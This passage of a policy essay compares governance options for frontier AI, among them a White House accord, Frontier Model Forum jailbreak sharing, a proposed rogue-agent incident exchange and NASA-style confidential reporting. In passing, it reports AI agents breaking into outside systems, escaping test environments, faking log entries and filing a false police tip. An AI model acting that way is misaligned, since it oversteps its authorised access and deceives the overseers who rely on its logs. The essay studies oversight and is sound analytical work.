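The closest counterpart in AI is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI division signed it on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

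The companies largely wrote the accord themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then sent other executives a draft, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), based on Semafor's reporting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

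The accord has four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* shows that each company has its own committee, so there is no shared body like INPO.

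These layers are useful because developers can be slow to notice what their models have done. An auditor who had tested whether OpenAI's monitoring could catch something like the Medicare breach might have found the gap beforehand.

But the accord leaves out most of what made INPO effective.

| | INPO, about 2010 | Responsible Care before outside certification | White House Accord, December 2026 |
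|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Mostly the company itself | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| How members compare | Common grades, which all chief executives hear | Informally, at industry meetings | No common grades |
| Cost of failing | Dearer insurance, pressure from peers | Possible expulsion | None specified |
| Regulator behind it | NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental Protection Agency, which does not enforce the codes | None with power to enforce the accord |

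The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. A company could also replace an auditor it found too strict, which a nuclear utility can't do with INPO. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from an accreditation system.

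Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, but Congress is currently at an impasse.

In October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also helps run its working group on the accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but its first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early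 warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, as of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

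An agreement ten weeks old can't fairly be expected to match INPO, which took years to earn its authority. But the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt parts of INPO's method without waiting for Congress. They could agree on one auditing body, fund it jointly, lend it engineers and let it read out grades to their chief executives in private. Four of the six already work together through the Frontier Model Forum, but they use it to exchange information, not to inspect one another. The oil spill commission would probably object to a trade body running the inspections, since it insisted that a safety institute for drilling stay separate from the industry's lobbyists.

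The companies cannot create the regulator themselves. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for three years, and its reactors stood idle for most of the third year because the NRC had the power to keep them shut. An AI developer that ignored its auditor under the accord would face no regulator with comparable power.

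## The case for coalitions in which rivals pool sensitive data

The Frontier Model Forum demands far less of its members than INPO does of utilities. Its members warn one another about attacks and weaknesses and keep most other information to themselves. Supporters of such coalitions think these warnings can prevent a lot of harm without requiring much trust between rivals. An attacker who gets past one company's safeguards will probably try the same method on the others, and the company that sees it first can warn them with little effort. Engineers at rival companies are also unusually well placed to understand the warning, because they build similar systems.

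A detailed warning can help a competitor's product team as well as its security team, and a leaked one can help an attacker. Coalitions in other fields have mostly dealt with these risks by sharing a small, checkable piece of what the sender knows.

### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed a directive encouraging the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Individual industries founded their own instead. Financial companies opened theirs in 1999, and electricity, health care, aviation and others followed. Most centres charge their member companies according to size.

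A typical contribution is an internet address an attack came from, or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The recipient can block either within minutes without knowing who was attacked or what was stolen. In 2012 and 2013, for example, hackers linked to Iran's government repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic. They attacked in waves, so the early victims could send technical details through the finance centre to banks the hackers had not yet reached.

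A bank may not want its rivals to know that it has had a break-in, so members of the finance centre can submit reports anonymously. Senders also mark each report under the Traffic Light Protocol to set how widely recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains this standard and issued the current version in 2022.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
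|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

An AI developer could mark a working jailbreak RED and send it to two engineers at a rival, then send a general description of the weakness, marked GREEN, to a wider group. The markings have no legal force of their own, so a centre has to rely on its membership contracts and on members knowing that they will stop receiving anything useful if they leak.

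A well-known problem with these centres is that some members use the shared information without contributing any. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model that, without some incentive to contribute, each company will try to free-ride on the others' security spending. Anonymity probably makes this worse, because members can't see who is contributing. Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June to protect open-source software, has a stricter entry rule and invites organisations that contribute engineers or money. It runs a shared incident response team and a single confidential process for disclosing flaws.

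In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats among the industries that run critical infrastructure. One reasonable argument for it is that existing centres are organised by industry, while a bank and a hospital may depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He has an interest in this view because he runs one of the existing channels, but he is probably right about the speed.

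A new centre would also have to share a different kind of information. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no signature to match. Companies would instead have to describe how the agent behaved and in what context. That description takes longer to write than an internet address and reveals more about the company that sends it.

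### Fingerprints of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos in December 2016, and the following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Some kinds of hash change only slightly when a picture is cropped or compressed, so a company can use them to recognise near copies.

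When a member removes a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to the database with a label for the type of content. Other members compare the hash with files on their own services, and each decides under its own rules how to handle a match. No member has to send the video itself or identify the person who posted it.

GIFCT faced a major test in March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, and the companies shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions. The rivals' cooperation was fast and useful, but the number of versions also shows how easily users can evade hash matching by editing the file.

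Jailbreaks would be harder to fingerprint because an attacker can completely reword a prompt and keep the trick that makes it work. A hash of the original wording would catch very little, so developers have to share the prompts themselves or explain the trick. Either would be dangerous if attackers obtained it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have to worry about customers who want the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Under a common protocol, each company compares orders with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, checks the customer's identity, and keeps records for at least eight years. If an order matches, a specialist considers whether the customer has a legitimate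 use for it. The manufacturers share the method and the reference data but generally keep their orders and customer lists private.

This protects trade secrets but prevents any company from seeing everything a customer is buying. In 2024, researchers including Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including members of the consortium, sent the fragments. Esvelt also helped found SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers a rival screening system, so he had a reason to look for gaps. SecureDNA's system encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences, so the supplier can't see the list and SecureDNA can't read the order.

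The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit independent of the manufacturers, started work in 2024. It gives away screening software, so a small company outside the consortium can screen orders without buying a system. It also controls access to some research that is too dangerous to publish in full.

A Microsoft team led by Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that AI design tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence so that screening software often missed it, while the toxin's predicted structure stayed much the same. The team confidentially warned the software's makers, and several improved their products before the researchers published in *Science* in October 2025. The improved versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) keeps the sensitive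 data and vets the scientists who ask for it.

This case is probably the best precedent for handling a jailbreak that affects several developers. Competitors learned privately of a weakness they shared and had time to fix it before the public learned of it. It helped that IBBIS did not sell a screening product and had no customers to lose.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up channels for sharing information. Its staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could exchange and how to protect it. Meanwhile, it tried a more limited form of sharing, briefing researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. In March 2025, all six members signed a voluntary agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF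 Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers three categories of information. Two have fairly close counterparts in cybersecurity, and the other is peculiar to AI.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, data poisoning | Private notice of a software flaw |
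| Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them | Likely attackers, methods of attack, technical indicators | An ISAC alert |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, or acting autonomously | None very close |

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes. Five are for defending their own systems: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding vulnerabilities, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. They may also use it to evaluate models, do safety research, write internal safety policies and develop models safely. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

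Safe development is the hardest of these uses to police. A company that trains a model on shared material changes a commercial product, and the other members can't easily tell whether the company has learned anything else from the material. The Forum has described legal and technical protections in general terms, but it has not publicly described any check on how recipients use the information.

The results sound encouraging. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate scientist or security engineer as easily as from an attacker. In May it said the first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

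All of these results come from the Forum, which has an interest in reporting success. Its updates contain no count of the items exchanged, no breakdown by company and no example of a weakness that one member fixed because another warned it. The Forum can't publish the jailbreaks, but an annual total would hardly help an attacker. GIFCT, which handles equally unpleasant material, has published the size of its database and the share of hashes under each label.

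There is little independent evidence, and it predates the agreement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%, against an average of 53%. But membership itself may have raised their scores, since two of the 30 indicators cover participation in a forum for sharing information. The six are also large companies with more staff to write public documents, and most were among the first to make the promises. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether any warning arrived in time to be useful.

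The incidents of summer 2026 were a chance to test information sharing through the Forum, since it counts autonomous behaviour among its capabilities of concern. If OpenAI had privately warned the other members in June about its agents' early escapes, Anthropic might have started searching its own test runs weeks sooner. There is no public sign that OpenAI did, but it had not yet recognised those escapes as near misses, so it may not have been keeping them secret.

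In February the Forum planned to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with governments where needed. In May it was still working on both, and it described the existing exchange among the six members as a pilot.

The more important gap is in the information that reaches government. Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers had been poorly informed about that trend. By then, the six companies had been exchanging information about such abilities for more than a year. The Forum also publishes reports, and many developers deal with government directly, so its private channel was never meant to be the only source. Still, his testimony is evidence that rivals can keep one another informed while officials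 remain poorly informed.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme specifically for incidents of this kind. Nvidia had launched the alliance on 27 July to develop open security tools for AI, and it had more than 120 members when the draft came out. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

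Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out what members would have to report. They would report when an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying it had believed the environment was simulated. Anthropic had told the models in its cybersecurity tests that their environment was simulated.

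The draft sets several deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive supplies the one for customers.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the organisations affected | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers after a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, where appropriate |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

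OpenAI's security team had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August. If these deadlines had applied and the clock had started then, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. The deadlines would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably fall outside the main list, because the model used a public form and didn't need to break into anything.

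Companies could delay or limit the 30-day report for security, legal or investigative reasons, and a company with a bad incident will usually have at least one such reason. Even so, the report would be faster than current practice. The security firm Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, measured from the agent's first action. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

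SAFE would ask for much more. Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, configurations, permissions and credentials. Reviewers would consider the human operators and suppliers as well as the model. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that they would ask, for instance, whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on. That question fits Anthropic's incidents closely, since the misconfigured test environment was a contractor's. SAFE could then recommend general precautions, such as blocking outgoing connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted targets are unclear.

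Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the harness, the software through which a model acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. He says the scheme follows NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The flight recorder comparison is helpful, but OpenAI's agents faked some of their log entries, so the recording would have to happen somewhere the agent can't write.

The draft offers no safe harbour, so regulators could still act on the facts and plaintiffs could still sue. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams have a strong habit of helping one another, but Soriano was describing reactions to a draft that nobody had yet had to follow. Once there is an incident to report, a company's lawyers may be less willing to share than its security team.

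SAFE remains a proposal. On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance has continued to grow. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the software company was joining, but did not mention SAFE. In November IT Brew quoted executives who said the field still lacked a standard way to disclose such incidents. By early December there was no public sign of a final text or a first report.

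Membership is a bigger problem than the slow start. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused five of the six incidents described earlier, were not in the alliance when it published the draft, and The Stack reported in September that they still had not joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had decided not to join because of concern that people could turn open-weight models, which anyone can download, into weapons. He called instead for compulsory safety testing of all models. The alliance promotes open models as a foundation of security, so a developer that disagrees has to join a body with the opposite view to support an incident exchange. The two companies would be easier to recruit if SAFE were a separate organisation.

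### How far competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically, but they usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects. They look at what the companies exchanged, how concentrated the industry is, and whether the exchange gave the companies a reason to compete less.

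Sharing technical data about attacks does well under this test. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, largely because the information is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Congress explicitly exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law in 2015. The same reasoning applies to information about most jailbreaks, and probably to most of what SAFE would collect.

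Information about capabilities of concern is riskier to share. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, it also reveals something about how far its research has got and perhaps when it will have a product. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing only the test method and the warning signs, through staff who have no part in product decisions. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, and it has deliberately kept the agreement narrow.

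Good intentions would not protect an agreement that went beyond pooling data. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Challengers would probably cite this case against an AI coalition that agreed to delay releases.

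Competition law can also help excluded companies join a coalition. The Associated Press is a news cooperative whose members pool their reporting, and its rules once let members obstruct the admission of competing newspapers. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that those rules violated antitrust law. An excluded AI developer relying on that case would still have to show that its exclusion harmed competition. But the case suggests that a coalition should admit companies on published criteria about security and good faith, and that existing members should not be able to veto a rival.

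Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls matter because giving certain technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. He also wanted clarity about when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public.

He singled out adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so developers have a security reason to tell one another who is doing it. But the company doing it may also be a competitor, and if several developers agreed to cut it off, the arrangement could look like a boycott. The guidance would be useful here because general assurances that safety cooperation is lawful don't settle such a case.

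### Who gets in, and who decides

Any private exchange leaves some developers out. The Forum's agreement does not include SpaceX's xAI division, which signed the White House accord, or the Chinese developers of powerful open-weight models. If six companies repair a weakness and a seventh never hears of it, attackers will exploit it in the seventh company's systems. Coalitions argue that a small group builds trust more quickly and leaks less. That is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the lesson after the members have repaired their systems.

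Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and a pilot, proposes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that reports should stay confidential and lessons should be public. He would allow exceptions only if they are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. This seems right, and it would be only a small burden on the companies. SAFE's drafters intend to publish tests, detection rules and guidance where appropriate, but they have not yet settled who decides what is appropriate.

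A more fundamental objection is that coalitions make decisions for the public that the public can't examine. In a 2020 essay, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements such as GIFCT "content cartels". She argued that shared decisions about what to remove can make a contested judgement look like a consensus and spread the largest platforms' views to smaller ones, while nobody outside can check them. GIFCT's early rules relied on a United Nations list of terrorist groups, which skewed its database heavily towards Islamist material. Hashes make sharing safe by concealing the material they refer to, but this also makes mistakes hard for outsiders to find.

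GIFCT replies that a match doesn't oblige a member to remove anything, since each company applies its own policy. It has also published transparency reports, commissioned a human rights assessment and widened its categories. These are improvements, but a small company with few moderators will probably remove whatever matches without further review.

AI developers could face the same criticism over dual-use prompts. If the Forum's members adopt the same guidance on which biology or hacking questions a model should refuse, a virologist turned away by one company may be turned away by the others too, with no body to hear her appeal. Competition for customers gives each company some reason not to refuse too much. The Forum could go further by publishing the principles behind its guidance and letting outside scientists test them for excessive refusals, while keeping the dangerous prompts secret.

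The companies that found a coalition also tend to keep control of it. Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter held seats on GIFCT's board as founders, while governments and civil society groups had an advisory committee. The Frontier Model Forum is a business league under US tax law, and the companies it serves support it financially, though Meserole notes that it has a policy against lobbying. SAFE's draft would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". Its backers promise that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings. Nvidia quickly transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which makes that promise somewhat more credible, but the foundation gets much of its own money from technology companies.

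Accascina objects that SAFE borrows from the aviation system but leaves out the public institution at its centre. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants their role settled before the pilot phase, because the categories and working relationships formed then will be hard to change. He cites the internet's system of names and addresses, where by his count international legitimacy took about 20 years to catch up with private management.

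One of Accascina's readers, Justin Philip Flores, raised a problem that better governance would not solve. Air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course even if the pilot doesn't report it, but an AI exchange receives only what its members choose to send. Flores asked what SAFE could offer without that kind of leverage. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which does not exist now.

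## The case for a public body that collects reports and cannot punish

The aviation reporting system that SAFE's backers cite as their model belongs to the US government, not to the airlines. NASA has run it since 1976. It collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and it can't punish the people who report. Supporters of this arrangement think people keep quiet mainly because they fear punishment. Only a government can promise that its own regulator won't act on a report, though an industry coalition can promise to keep the report secret.

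### Why the regulator brought in NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

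The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA also fined pilots and suspended their licences, so anyone who reported a mistake was admitting it to the agency that could ground them. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by AOPA, the main association of private pilots.

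Within a year the FAA handed the work to NASA, whose researchers studied human error in flying and which had no part in enforcement or accident investigation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the legal protection (NASA slides, 2021), so NASA is not financially independent of the regulator here. However, the FAA gave up access to the reporters' names.

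### From a report to an alert

In 2023, NASA received a report about a radio beacon called Gipper, in airspace that Chicago controllers handle. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the holding pattern there, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. A pilot who followed the pilots' chart might not have flown where the controller expected. NASA sent out a notice, and an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be correct by 5 October.

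NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to such a report. It arrives online or by post, and NASA stamps it with the date and time. Within five working days, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it and decide how fully to process it. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they remove the identifying details and alert whoever has the authority to fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. They send an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, like the Gipper charts. NASA can't order a repair, but it can raise the matter again in a monthly teleconference with the FAA.

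The analysts sort every report into broad categories but fully analyze only some. For these, they combine reports of the same event into one record, code it using a standard set of terms, and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. These calls are a good reason to make a system confidential instead of anonymous, since analysts can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions.

After the analysis, NASA cuts off the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes the names of people and companies from the rest, checks the coding and puts the record in a public database. Then it destroys the paper and electronic originals. According to NASA, no reporter's identity has ever been exposed. Destroying the originals protects reporters better than a promise of secrecy, because a court can't order NASA to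 produce a document that no longer exists.

### The terms of the penalty waiver

One of the two legal protections for reporters is a federal regulation that bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to discipline anyone. The regulation makes an exception for accidents and criminal offences. GAJSC, a joint government and industry committee, warns private pilots about this exception on its page *Report a Safety Issue*. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

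The second protection is a waiver of penalties, for cases where the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
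3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have become aware.

The returned strip is the proof for the fourth condition. The waiver is narrower than "immunity" suggests, because the finding stays on the pilot's record and the waiver doesn't mention permanent loss of a licence.

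Similar terms for AI would protect developers less than they might hope. The alarms inside OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July 2026 were near misses and might have qualified. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company, so it looks more like an accident. A 10-day deadline counted from when OpenAI logged the Medicare breach would have passed by 22 August, 19 days before the company wrote to the Australian agency. The words "should have become aware" are particularly useful for AI, because a developer that dismissed an alarm could lose its protection 10 days later. Companies would therefore have a reason to search their logs, which they don't have under ordinary deadlines counted from discovery.

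But the FAA's waiver protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. Pilots have licences to lose and can file reports without asking their airline. Engineers at AI developers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer than the government. The designers of an AI reporting system modelled on NASA's would therefore have to decide whether to seek reports from companies, their staff or both, and offer each group something different. The evidence on whether such waivers produce more reports comes from several industries.

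### Many reports, but no accident rate

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Monthly intake varies, and in February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 3% from mechanics.

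These figures can't measure safety, because the number of reports depends on how many events happened and what share of them people chose to report, and nobody knows that share. Suppose two airlines fly equally often. Pilots at the first make 100 altitude errors and report 60 of them, while pilots at the second make 200 and report 40. The first airline looks worse in the database even though its pilots made half as many errors.

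Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Monthly intake is now about 25 times what it was when the program began, but that does not mean American flying has become 25 times as dangerous.

The waiver distorts the sample further, because a pilot who suspects the FAA saw a mistake on radar has more reason to file than one whose mistake went unseen. The encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* adds that many airlines now monitor flight data automatically and encourage pilots to file a report when the data triggers an alert, which may change what NASA receives. It warns that people have often treated the database as statistically valid when it isn't.

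The reports are still good evidence that a hazard exists and of how it arises. For the Gipper charts, one report was enough. The reports also give a minimum count. If 50 reports of an event remain after analysts combine duplicates, it happened at least 50 times. NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at low altitude and to the origins of the system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

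The same caution would apply to AI. If reports of agents escaping from test environments doubled in a year, the cause could be more escapes, better monitoring or a new waiver. To calculate the rate of escapes, one would need to know how many runs the developers had searched, a figure Anthropic gave for its first review.

### SafeOCS and the law on statistics

A second American model, SafeOCS, relies on the law that protects answers to government surveys. It collects reports of near misses and equipment failures from the offshore oil and gas industry, which drills on the outer continental shelf (OCS), the federal seabed. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, arranged the program in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But the program is run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which compiles figures on subjects such as freight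 and air travel.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, first passed in 2002, covers what the bureau collects. An agency that gathers data under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes may not release it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. The Act expressly rules out regulatory, law enforcement and court uses that affect an identifiable respondent, as well as release under the Freedom of Information Act. An official who knowingly breaks the pledge commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

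NASA protects reporters by destroying the information that identifies them. The statistics bureau can keep that information because the law stops anyone from using it against the reporters. This helps research, because analysts can connect several reports from one company or return to an old report when a new one makes it look important. It would matter more for AI incidents than it does for aviation, since the useful evidence is often a long log that is very hard to de-identify and that investigators have to read more than once.

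SafeOCS also shows that compulsory reports need not go to an enforcer. Since 2016 federal rules have required offshore operators to report failures of blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency, and these reports go to the statistics bureau. Because the reports are compulsory and the bureau can compare them with how long the rigs were working, it can estimate a failure rate, which NASA can't do from voluntary reports. The estimate still depends on operators obeying the rule, and a regulator that can't see individual reports will find it harder to catch operators that don't report.

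Statistical confidentiality has a serious drawback when a particular installation is in danger. If a report shows that a rig has a serious fault, the bureau can't tell the regulator which rig it is unless the company agrees. Confidentiality also makes it harder to publish data on a small industry, because a table with only one or two companies in a category reveals who they are, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than offshore operators.

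### Three federal channels for AI

For AI, the US government has one proposal that follows NASA's model and two working channels that partly resemble it. The first channel involves the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models for the government and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

| | Who runs it | What enters | Who sees it |
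|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Hub (proposed in 2024) | Probably NIST | Harm, plausible harm and dangerous capabilities, from companies, researchers and the public | Hub staff and other agencies; contributors and the public see less detail |
| Voluntary channel in the guidance of October 2026 | CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Control incidents and near misses, mainly from training and testing | CAISSI and the NSA |
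| Gold Eagle (launched in July 2026) | The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Flaws in software, found with the help of AI | The agencies, then the software's makers and organisations that need to repair it |

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed the hub, using NASA's system as one model. They chose NIST because it sets standards without enforcing them and works well with companies. The hub's forms would allow a lot of information but require very little, and reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Employees would be protected from retaliation, so the hub could learn of incidents that their employer preferred to hide.

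The proposal includes a sensible answer to free-riding. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data, but only if they let the hub share redacted versions of their own reports.

The hub would offer much weaker protection from punishment than NASA's system does. Croxton and colleagues would let its staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They propose limiting retribution against companies that volunteer reports, but don't specify how. NASA's reporters don't have to rely on the FAA's restraint, because the FAA never gets their names. The hub would also need money from Congress. Croxton and colleagues estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, and CAISSI's entire allocation is $10 million.

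#### The October 2026 guidance

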